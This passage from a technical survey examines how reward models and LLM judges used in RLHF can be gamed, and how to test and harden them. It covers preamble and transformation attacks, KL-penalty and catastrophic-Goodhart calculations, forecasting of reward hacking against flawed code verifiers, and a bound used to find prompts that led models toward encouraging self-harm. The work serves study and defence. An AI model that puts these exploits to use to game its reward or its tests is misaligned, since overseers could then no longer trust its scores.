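$$\left(R - R' - \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)} - \ln\frac{\pi(p')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p')}\right]\right)^2$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the generator before training. Alazraki and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.03. If the scores are 8 and 7, the loss reaches zero when the bracket equals $1/0.03 \approx 33$ nats, so training pushes the generator to favor the better preamble by a factor of $e^{33}$ more than it did at the start. With such a weak penalty, preambles can drift far from normal language. A generator built on Llama 3.1 8B produced preambles that repeated phrases or were strings of meaningless letters, and they still raised the judge's scores.

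The training questions came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and the test questions came from MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. The table gives average scores for answers by Command R7B, a small chat model. The other attacks edit finished answers by lengthening them, adding a supposedly refined version, or appending a phrase that earlier researchers optimized to raise scores.

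| Attack | Command R+ (used in training) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 7.58 | 6.40 | 9.02 |
| Lengthening | 7.31 | 7.36 | 5.61 | 8.74 |
| Refinement | 7.61 | 7.71 | 6.39 | 9.18 |
| Optimized phrase | 7.41 | 7.33 | 6.06 | 8.94 |
| Trained preambles | 7.93 | 8.07 | 6.71 | 9.44 |

The preambles raised the training judge's score by 0.64 points, twice the gain from refinement. Between half and three-quarters of the gain carried over to the three judges not used in training. With a larger chat model, Llama 3.1 70B, the gain was only 0.16 points. That is 0.05 more than the optimized phrase achieved, a difference too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

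The preambles did not improve the answers. Accuracy on math and reasoning questions, averaged over the three chat models, was 45.9% without preambles and 44.2% with them. Human experts rated Command R7B's answers 6.22 on average without preambles and 6.24 with them. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that layout explains the higher scores, since the answers to math and reasoning questions written with preambles had more distinct paragraphs and clearer headings.

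If reward models share a tendency to score tidy layouts higher, that would also explain why the attack transferred so well, whereas Adv-RM's exploits hardly transferred between reward models. Adv-RM steers its attacker away from errors that two reward models share. The preamble generator has no such restriction, so it can find some flaws that Adv-RM misses.

Answers written with preambles were hard to detect. Annotators who knew attacks were possible flagged 14% of them, compared with 12% of ordinary answers and 97% of answers with the optimized phrase. A perplexity filter missed 90% of the answers with preambles but only 4% of those with the phrase.

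But most of these answers aren't exploits in the strict sense, because people found them about as good as before. The attack shows that the judge overrates a style by roughly half a point. To measure an exploit rate, a tester would have to check how often this bonus makes the judge score a bad answer above a good one.

### Fixed transformations

A tester can also skip the search and apply a prepared list of changes to existing responses. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to response pairs from the original RewardBench. Most, such as paraphrasing or adding typos, change both responses in the same way, so the ranking should not change.

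The transformations often lowered accuracy. For a reward model that the researchers trained in the usual way, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 points in each category. The researchers also tested ten leading public reward models. Among the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate one on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

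These losses aren't exploit rates. If typos in both answers make a reward model rank them at random, its accuracy falls to 50%, but a policy gains nothing by adding typos. Transformations that treat the two answers differently are more informative. In RewardBench's math problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy in one case fell from above 95% to 73%. About 27% of the boxed wrong answers therefore scored at least as high as the correct ones, and a policy can easily learn to box its final answers.

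The benchmark in *HARVE* (2026) measures exploits more directly, because each pair contains a good response and one that games the reward. Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. Accuracy in individual categories could be much lower. In the "Hedge Stripping" category, a model with 3 billion parameters scored the good response higher only 21.4% of the time. Larger models were not always more robust, since the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

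In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) designed three transformations for process reward models. They added steps that restate earlier ones, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, and inserted phrases such as "clearly". None of these should change whether the final answer is correct. The table shows how often each transformation raised a solution's score by more than 10%, across 4,687 math solutions.

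| Process reward model | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

RLHFlow-PRM looks robust, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness to begin with, compared with 0.34 or more for the other models.

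Restating steps can raise a score by simple arithmetic if the solution's score is the average of its step scores. Suppose a solution has $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$, and the attacker adds $m$ steps with average score $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$. If the original steps keep their scores, the solution's score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r)$$

For example, adding two safe restatements that score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the solution's score to 0.7. Correct but useless steps can dilute the effect of a bad step in a wrong solution. For Math-Shepherd, restatements lowered the average score by 0.027 but raised 22.4% of the scores by more than a tenth. A policy that learns when to add restatements could therefore exploit the reward model even if they lower scores on average.

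The percentages in the table aren't exploit rates, because they include correct solutions, whose higher scores do no harm. The relative threshold is also easier to pass for solutions with low scores. A solution at 0.10 passes if it gains just over 0.01, but one at 0.95 can never pass if the maximum score is 1. Human annotators judged that reordering had damaged 11.3% of a sample of solutions. Such damage should lower scores, so it can't easily explain why so many rose.

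*Reward Under Attack* found that rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness nearly always moved the score by less than 0.1. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for the Qwen model, because a rise from 0.50 to 0.56 is within that limit and still exceeds Shihab and colleagues' 10% threshold. *Reward Under Attack* also uses the lowest step score for the Qwen model. An extra step can't directly raise that score, though it may change how the model scores later steps. A tester should therefore combine step scores in the same way as the planned training run.

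Transformations that should lower the score can also reveal failures. When the same researchers paired solutions with unrelated questions, the Skywork 7B model's scores typically fell by about 0.8, but the Qwen model's scores hardly changed. A policy trained against the Qwen model could in principle earn a high reward with a fluent solution to a different problem.

### What a fixed list cannot find

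A list of flaws includes only those that somebody thought of. Wu and colleagues designed their transformations without reference to any particular reward model, and they expect learned attacks to do more damage. Shihab and colleagues also acknowledge that an adversary that adapts to the reward model might find more failures. In *Reward Under Attack*, trained policies reached rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. In the Qwen model's case, the answers were almost empty, an exploit that rephrasing a solution or corrupting its steps would not have revealed.

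Fixed lists also tend to test one change at a time, but a policy can combine several. Even testing every pair of 28 transformations would require 378 combinations. And a list can't show how high a bad answer's score could go, because the procedure doesn't search for higher scores.

### Choosing a method

A tester with a small budget should start with fixed transformations, particularly those that improve only the bad answer's appearance. Applying all 28 of Wu and colleagues' transformations to 512 pairs would take at most about 29,000 scores. REFORM can take 2,560 scores for one 512-token answer with $k = 5$, or about 1.3 million for 512 such answers.

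All three approaches work with score-only access, but REFORM depends on small differences in score between unfinished answers. A judge that returns whole numbers from 1 to 10 will often give all five candidates the same score. The preamble generator can learn from coarse scores, and it can use a chat model available only through an online service. It is the better choice when the tester controls neither the judge nor the chat model and has the resources to train the generator.

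A tester who needs readable examples of bad answers should use REFORM's rule for falsely high scores and have people or a strong judge confirm that each answer is bad. Preambles also produce readable answers, but most of these answers are no worse than the chat model's usual ones. An attack such as TOMPA is better for finding the highest score that worthless text can reach, because requiring readable text would only restrict the search.

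## Estimating whether ordinary training would reach an exploit

An attack can find an exploit that ordinary RLHF would not produce. The exploit must receive enough extra reward to outweigh the KL penalty, or the best policy under the RLHF objective will rarely generate it. The policy must also generate it at least once during training, or the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. An exploit can easily meet only one of these conditions.

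### What the best policy would do

Suppose the SFT model writes the exploit with probability $p_0$ and the trained policy writes it with probability $p$. Suppose also that every other answer to the prompt has the same score, and that the exploit scores $\Delta$ points higher. The policy then has no reason to change the relative probabilities of the other answers, and the RLHF objective depends only on $p$, apart from a constant:

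$$J(p) = p\,\Delta - \beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the exploit's prior odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the general form of this result, in which the best policy reweights each response by the exponential of its reward.

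The multiplier is extremely sensitive to $\beta$. Suppose the SFT model produces an exploit once in a billion answers, and the exploit has an advantage of 2 points. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the best policy produces the exploit in about a third of its answers. At $\beta = 0.2$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the best policy produces the exploit in about 2 of every 100,000 answers.

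Ordinary answers don't all have the same score, so $\Delta$ should be measured from $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, averaged over the SFT model's ordinary answers. This is always at least as high as their mean score. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, it exceeds the mean by $s^2/2\beta$. With $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 1.25 points, so an exploit 2 points above the mean has an effective advantage of only 0.75. The best policy would write the exploit about twice in a million answers, because it would shift probability to rare ordinary answers that score even higher. But those answers lie about five standard deviations above the mean, and the SFT model writes answers that high only roughly 3 times in 10 million. If training doesn't find them, the exploit should be compared with average answers, and the simpler calculation using the mean score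 is closer to the truth.

### A small KL divergence can hide a common exploit

Testers sometimes take comfort from a low KL divergence at the end of training. It is weak evidence against rare exploits. Raising a one-in-a-billion response to 10% of all answers costs

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{10^{-9}} + 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{1-10^{-9}} \approx 1.84 - 0.09 = 1.75 \text{ nats}$$

This is less than a third of the roughly 6 nats that best-of-1,000 sampling uses. Raising the exploit to 1% of answers takes only 0.15 nats. The large logarithm applies only to the answers that use the exploit, so the average over all answers stays small.

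Actual training code can penalise rare exploits even less. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes the common practice of estimating the KL divergence from sampled responses and clipping extreme log ratios to keep training stable. Suppose the code subtracts $\beta$ times the clipped ratio from the reward, with a limit of 10 nats and $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty on any response then never exceeds 1 point. A one-in-a-billion exploit with an advantage of 1.5 points would make up 0.3% of the best policy's answers under the exact penalty, but more than 99% under the clipped penalty.

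### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a KL penalty can protect against errors in the reward. Their answer depends on the tail of the reward distribution, or how quickly responses become rarer as the score rises. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. The proof builds such a policy by raising the total probability of all responses that score above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. Because these responses score at least $t$, they add at least about $c$ to the average reward, however high the threshold. As the threshold rises, the policy produces these responses less often, and under a heavy tail the KL divergence falls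 towards zero.

The table compares a heavy tail, where the share of responses above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, with a light tail, where the share is $e^{-t}$. In both cases $c = 1$. The average reward rises by about 1.5 points under the heavy tail and 1 point under the light one.

| Threshold | Share of answers above it after the change | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
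| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward this way without improving its answers. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing than that training would end there.

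Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty improves the best policy's answers without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and they attribute the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed to errors that were not independent of quality.

One of the paper's examples shows how the result can fail when error depends on quality. Quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest proxy scores come almost entirely from answers in that range with large errors. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, the average quality of the selected answers should approach 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the better answers in that range need a smaller error to reach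 the same score. With either value, stronger selection stops improving quality.

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models to see which kind of tail real reward models have. They also scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores of the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were more ambiguous but still consistent with a light tail.

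Sampling can't reveal much about responses rarer than one in 16,000, so Kwa and colleagues also used a faster variant of GCG to search for high-scoring strings of 133 tokens. The best string scored 1.9 points above Llama's average and had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama, or about −10 per token. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 points. The KL penalty therefore works well against this string, at least. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search might have missed better strings. They also tested only two reward models, both much older than those TOMPA attacked.

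### Whether training would ever sample it

A policy can also fail to use an exploit because training never samples it. If the SFT model writes an exploit once in a billion answers, about 999 in 1,000 runs that sample a million answers each would never sample it, however much reward it earns. The exploit in the earlier calculation would almost certainly be absent from the actual policy's answers, even though it would make up a third of the best policy's answers at $\beta = 0.1$.

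This calculation holds the exploit's probability fixed at its starting value, but training changes that probability. An exploit is much easier to discover if incomplete versions also earn extra reward. Suppose it consists of three independent habits, such as a particular heading, a stock phrase and a made-up citation, and the SFT model shows each in one answer out of a thousand. All three occur together once in a billion answers. If each habit raises the score by itself, a million samples contain about a thousand examples of each, and training can make them common one at a time. If only the full combination raises the score, training can't reinforce it until all three happen to appear in the same answer. A tester can distinguish these cases by removing parts of an exploit and scoring what remains.

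The average probability can also hide a few unusually susceptible prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 led to the exploit 1% of the time and the others never did, a test on 128 prompts would have a 99% chance of including none of the susceptible ones. A training run with 100,000 prompts and ten answers to each would include about ten of them and would sample the exploit about once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in deployment. It estimates the probability that each query produces a target behavior, and uses the largest probabilities in a small test to forecast risks across orders of magnitude more queries.

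### Applying both calculations to gibberish

TOMPA's best gibberish scored an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, that advantage offsets 263 nats of improbability. Responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and if each token added even 1 nat, a full-length gibberish response would have 2,048 nats of improbability. On these figures, the best policy would essentially never write such a response.

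The best policy uses an exploit when the exploit's improbability in nats, divided by its reward advantage in points, is below about $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that threshold is 10 nats per point.

| Exploit | Improbability (nats) | Advantage (points) | Price (nats per point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented one-in-a-billion exploit | 20.7 | 2 | 10 |
| TOMPA's gibberish at 1 nat per token | 2,048 | 26.3 | 78 |
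| Kwa and colleagues' optimized string | 1,340 | 1.9 | 703 |

The number of nats a lead in reward can offset depends on the scale of the rewards, which varies between reward models. Training code also often rescales scores. If it divided TOMPA's lead by a standard deviation of 5, the lead would shrink to 5.3 points and offset only 53 nats. GRPO divides by the spread within each group of responses. If one of eight responses is gibberish and the other seven have equal scores, the gibberish gets an advantage of about 2.6 whether it leads by 2 points or by 26. The formula for the optimum doesn't apply directly to such a run, because the normalization changes the size of the lead before the policy is updated.

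The improbability is also only a guess until someone runs the text through the SFT model and adds up the log-probabilities. Kwa and colleagues' string suggests that gibberish can add about 10 nats per token, but TOMPA's text consists largely of repeated fragments, which language models predict easily. If the first 20 tokens add 10 nats each and the rest add 0.02 nats each, the improbability of the whole response is only 241 nats. The best policy would then write it almost all the time, but no realistic training run would ever sample it, because its starting probability is $e^{-241}$.

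The probability of a single string is also misleading because any particular good answer is very improbable, and good answers are common only because there are so many of them. An exploit should therefore be judged by the total probability of all the strings that share the flaw. At 1 nat per token, TOMPA's gibberish falls 1,785 nats short, and an average of 2.4 interchangeable tokens at each position would close this gap. At 10 nats per token, it would take about 19,000 interchangeable tokens at each position, which is hard to believe when random tokens score so badly.

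The token mapping made an exploit easier for the attacker to find than it would be for an ordinary policy, which has no such mapping. Under random permutation, 1.1% of the attacker's responses to the Llama-based target beat GPT-5's answers before training, so a first success would take about 90 attempts on average. An ordinary policy also probably couldn't reach the exploit gradually through partial gibberish, because the identity-mapping responses scored highly only near their full length.

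### Importance sampling

To find out how often a policy produces an exploit, one can simply sample answers and count, but this requires billions of samples for an event with a probability of one in a billion. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the event is common. It then weights each success by how much less likely the text is under the policy. If $\pi$ is the policy and $q$ the proposal, the estimate from $m$ samples is

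$$\hat P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E(y_i)\,\frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $E(y_i)$ is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise.

The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce everything the policy can, but it can be badly wrong in a typical experiment. Suppose a policy reaches an exploit by accident with probability $10^{-4}$ and by deliberate reasoning with probability $10^{-8}$. Under the proposal, 99.9% of samples reach it by deliberate reasoning and 0.1% by accident. In 90% of experiments with 100 samples, no sample reaches it by accident, and the estimate is about $10^{-8}$, 10,000 times too low. In most of the others, one sample does, and the estimate is about $10^{-3}$, ten times too high.

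In 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested whether importance sampling could warn of reward hacking before it became visible. The researchers built about 1,200 programming problems covering 26 types of exploit. Each problem had a flawed verifier and a secure one, and a program counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed verifier but failed the secure one. One flawed verifier skipped all its tests if a certain phrase appeared in the code. The prompts included hints about the flaws.

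They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on examples of exploits and saved checkpoints along the way. To build the proposal, they used a method they call reasoning interpolation:

1. Fine-tune a second copy of the model, the donor, to answer problems with exploits and no reasoning.
2. Let the donor solve problems with reasoning. It still produced exploits about 34% of the time, usually after reasoning about the flaw.
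3. Give the first few words of that reasoning to the model under test, let it continue, and weight each exploit by the relative probability of those words under the two models.

Training never directly targeted the donor's reasoning, so that reasoning should still look natural to the original model. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 and led to exploits 4.1% of the time. Openings from a fine-tuned model of another family led to exploits almost as often, at 3.8%, but their log-probability averaged −44.5. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −28.8 and led to exploits only 0.5% of the time. Longer openings from the donor were more effective but much less probable: at 100 words, they led to exploits 18.6% of the time, with an average log-probability of −145.9.

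The researchers compared the resulting estimates with exploit rates from direct sampling.

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0\times10^{-9}$ | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ |
| 6 | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | $3.0\times10^{-3}$ |
| 15 | $5.0\times10^{-8}$ | $4.5\times10^{-3}$ |
| 25 | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $1.1\times10^{-2}$ |
| 44 | $1.2\times10^{-2}$ | $6.6\times10^{-2}$ |
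| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The early estimates were far too low. The estimate at checkpoint 1 implies 0.003 exploits in a million samples, while the rate from direct sampling implies 290. The direct-sampling rate is uncertain because it rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, around $2.4\times10^{-5}$, is 8,000 times the checkpoint 1 estimate. The later estimates above 1 are impossible as probabilities and show how much a few large weights can distort the average.

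The early exploits explain much of the error. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits came without any reasoning about cheating, compared with 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. At first the model found most exploits by accident while trying to solve the problem, so openings that planned a cheat missed the most likely way to reach one. A test of a reward model could have the same problem if the attacker writes deliberate flattery while the SFT model habitually overpraises users.

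For four types of exploit that appeared late, the estimate at checkpoint 25 was $8.1\times10^{-4}$ and the rate from direct sampling was $9.9\times10^{-4}$. EleutherAI doesn't treat this as evidence that the method works for rarer exploits, because estimates for the other types improved at about the same point in training.

### Using the trend as a warning

Although the estimates were poor, their rate of change predicted which exploits would become common. For each combination of model and exploit type, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. The rate did so in 6 of the 16 cases. EleutherAI measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

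| Prediction method | Through checkpoint 5 or 6 | Through checkpoint 12 or 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning interpolation | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Same method, donor from another family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Openings from a prompted model | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Six positive and ten negative cases form 60 pairs, so an AUC of 0.90 means that about 54 pairs were in the right order. Most of these comparisons were easy because eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, which never learned to exploit the verifiers. The other two came from the model trained on exploits. If that model's eight slopes had been in random order, the chance of both negatives ranking last would have been 1 in 28. This is weak evidence that the trend can distinguish exploits within one model.

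The write-up is also unclear about how new the exploits were to the model. It states that the training and test types didn't overlap, but it describes training on the 611 test problems. The reported numbers of steps and epochs fit 611 problems better than the 674 in the training set. If the model trained on the test problems, the rising exploit rates were much easier to predict than they seem.

EleutherAI used supervised training, in which every example shows the model an exploit. In reinforcement learning, the model has to discover the exploit itself, so the study doesn't test how hard exploits are to discover. The study's verifiers also only pass or fail a program, while a reward model gives graded scores that can reward partial progress towards an exploit. EleutherAI recommends testing the trend in real reinforcement learning runs before relying on it.

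### The propensity bound

Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt, of the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, developed a related method in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page, describes their propensity bound (PRBO) as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a stated criterion. If $S(x,y)$ is a judge's score for how well response $y$ shows the behavior, the bound is

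$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{S(x,y)}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[S(x,y) + \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log q(y\mid x)\big]$$

The left side equals the logarithm of an importance-sampling average, while the right side averages the logarithms. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the right side can't exceed the left. If $S$ is 0 for an exploit and very negative for anything else, the left side is the log-probability of an exploit.

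Taking the logarithm first makes the result much steadier, because one huge weight can no longer dominate it. In the example with accidental and deliberate routes, the bound hardly varies between sets of samples, but it is about −18.4, which corresponds to a probability of $10^{-8}$, 10,000 times below the true value. A high bound is therefore good evidence that a policy can reach an exploit, but a low one may only mean that the proposal uses an unlikely route.

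For a proposal that produces only exploits, the right side is minus its KL divergence from the policy. Suppose every response from a readable attacker were an exploit, and the attacker's KL divergence from the SFT model were 9 nats. The SFT model would then produce such exploits with a probability of at least $e^{-9}$, or about 1 in 8,000, so a million samples from it on the same prompts would contain at least 120 on average. ARA already trains its Hacker with a KL penalty towards the SFT model, so the calculation would take little extra compute there once a reference judgment had identified the real exploits.

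Transluce instead used the bound to train language models to write prompts that lead other models to rare behavior. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that rewarding only successful prompts gave too sparse a signal. Under the bound, a prompt receives more reward as the behavior becomes more likely, even before the target model shows it. Transluce used this method to find ordinary-seeming prompts that led open models to encourage self-harm. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) adds responses sampled directly from the target model, which become useful once the prompts begin to work.

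A high bound on a specially written prompt doesn't show that ordinary training would reach the behavior, because RLHF draws its prompts from a fixed dataset, which may not include that prompt. Schwettmann similarly points out that finding a situation that causes a failure in deployment doesn't show how often that situation occurs. To estimate whether training would reach an exploit, a tester should compute the bound on prompts from the planned training run.

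### Extrapolating from a more exploitable model

Importance sampling needs at least one example of the rare event. Activation extrapolation can give a positive estimate even when a search finds no example, because it fits a distribution to a model's internal values or outputs and estimates how far the event lies in the tail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the two methods on small language models. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary sampling.

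Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, estimate how often a model fails by using a second model that fails more often. They mix the two models' logits (the raw scores for each next token), measure the failure rate at mixtures where failures are common, and extrapolate to the safer model alone. For example, if the failure rate is 10% for the second model alone, 1% when it makes up 80% of the mixture, and 0.1% when it makes up 60%, the extrapolated rate for the safer model is one in a million. They report needing 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

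For a reward model test, an attacker trained from the SFT model could serve as the second model. The prediction depends on the logarithm of the failure rate continuing to fall linearly, which Pernice and Aranguri describe as an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. Even a 10% error in the slope would change the example's prediction by a factor of about three.

Any estimate for the SFT model goes out of date as training changes the policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes RePULSe, a method that learns a proposal for rare, low-reward outputs and keeps sampling them while the policy trains. Exploits have high proxy rewards, so adapting RePULSe to find them would need a reference judgment to identify the bad answers. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* describes a check that takes less compute and can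 be used during a run. It amplifies the difference between a model's logits before and after training, so that rare behavior introduced by training appears more often. Applied to an early RLHF checkpoint, this could reveal an exploit that the policy has begun to learn but still produces too rarely for ordinary sampling to catch.

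## Retraining the reward model on the failures found

The exploits an attack finds can become training data. An adversarial preference pair consists of a normal response, marked as preferred, and an exploit, marked as rejected. A reward model trained on enough of these pairs should learn to score such exploits lower, which would leave a policy fewer ways to raise its score without improving its answers.

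### The procedure

Retraining takes five steps:

1. Confirm with a reference judgment that the exploits are bad.
2. Pair each exploit with a normal response to the same prompt.
3. Add the pairs to the original preference data.
4. Train a new reward model from scratch on the combined data.
5. Attack the new reward model with a newly trained attacker. Repeat the cycle until the attack fails or further rounds stop helping.

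Because Adv-RM's attacks succeed so often, Bukharin and colleagues label every answer that passes its filter as rejected, without human annotation. For the preferred response, they use one from the SFT model that the target reward model scores above its average for the prompt, to avoid presenting a poor answer as the better one. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original data and stop after two rounds, when their attack no longer succeeds.

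Pathmanathan and Huang generate new answers only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier research suggests that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. For each of these pairs, REFORM generates a good answer that scores too low and a bad answer that scores too high. The good answer becomes the preferred answer in one new pair, and the bad answer becomes the rejected answer in another.

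A filter is then supposed to discard new answers that don't reverse the reward model's ranking. But both datasets grew by 10%, the Anthropic dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790 and the PKU dataset from 73,907 to 81,297, which is two new pairs for every selected one. So the filter seems to have removed nothing, or the researchers replaced what it removed. Either would be surprising, because low-loss pairs are the hardest to reverse. On a pair with a loss of 0.01, for example, the preferred answer scores 4.6 points higher than the other.

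Training the old reward model further on only the new pairs takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but it can make the model much less accurate. When Pathmanathan and Huang tried this on the PKU data, accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty on changes to the last hidden layer raised accuracy only to 52.3%. Full retraining on the combined data gave 67.0%.

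Fine-tuning seems much safer if the new data includes ordinary preference pairs. *HARVE* fine-tuned eight reward models on five ordinary pairs for every pair from its benchmark of gamed responses. Accuracy rose by about 7 points on average in the categories where each model had been weakest. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, never fell by more than 0.6 points.

Most of the GPU time in Adv-RM goes to the attacks. Conventional RLHF with 8-billion-parameter models took 224 A100 GPU hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM added 192 hours for an attacker and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds brought the total to 672. To show that the attack no longer works, a tester needs to run another 192-hour attack on the final reward model, which would bring the total to 864.

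### Penalizing score increases directly

Tamber and colleagues harden their reward models without collecting exploits first. During training, they make a single edit to each response $y$, such as a typo, a HotFlip token swap or an inserted unrelated sentence. If the edited response $\tilde y$ scores higher than the original, the training loss includes the penalty

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r_\theta(x,\tilde y) - r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2$$

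An edit that raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9 adds $0.16w$ to the loss, and an edit that lowers the score adds nothing. This penalty suits small edits better than a preference pair would, because the loss on a preference pair never reaches zero. Training on the pair would keep pushing the two scores apart, even though one typo makes an answer only slightly worse.

Their combined method also trains on embeddings that PGD has shifted to raise the preference loss. The full loss is

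$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{PGD}} + 2w\,\max\big(0,\; r_\theta(x,\tilde y) - r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary preference loss and $L_{\text{PGD}}$ is the same loss with the shifted embeddings. The researchers doubled $w$ because the preference loss now appears twice. They also tried training the reward model to give paraphrases equal scores, but left this out of the combination because it helped little.

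The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter reward model after different kinds of training. The average number of steps is in parentheses, with failures counted as 512 steps.

| Training | Typos and word edits | HotFlip | Masked-language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Typos and word edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
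| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on single edits gave some protection against searches that make hundreds of edits. Each method also helped against attacks it didn't train on, though usually less than against those it did. Masked-language-model swaps, which none of the methods trained on, still succeeded at least 96% of the time but needed more steps.

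Protecting the reward model with the combined method reduced its accuracy only slightly, from an average of 63.3 to 62.9 on two benchmarks. The loss on held-out preference pairs improved slightly.

### Effects on later RLHF

A hardened reward model is useful only if it leads to better policies. When Bukharin and colleagues used real preference data, policies trained against their hardened reward model kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. But in their simulation, the best gold score rose only slightly, so a team that stopped ordinary RLHF at exactly the right step would get nearly as good a policy. That step is hard to find without expensive human evaluation, so Adv-RM mostly protects teams that train for too long.

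Adv-RM also raised the reward model's RewardBench score from 83.29 to 83.99. The gain came from difficult chat questions and reasoning, while scores on easier chat and safety fell a little. The higher overall score is weak evidence of better accuracy because the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which training checkpoint to keep.

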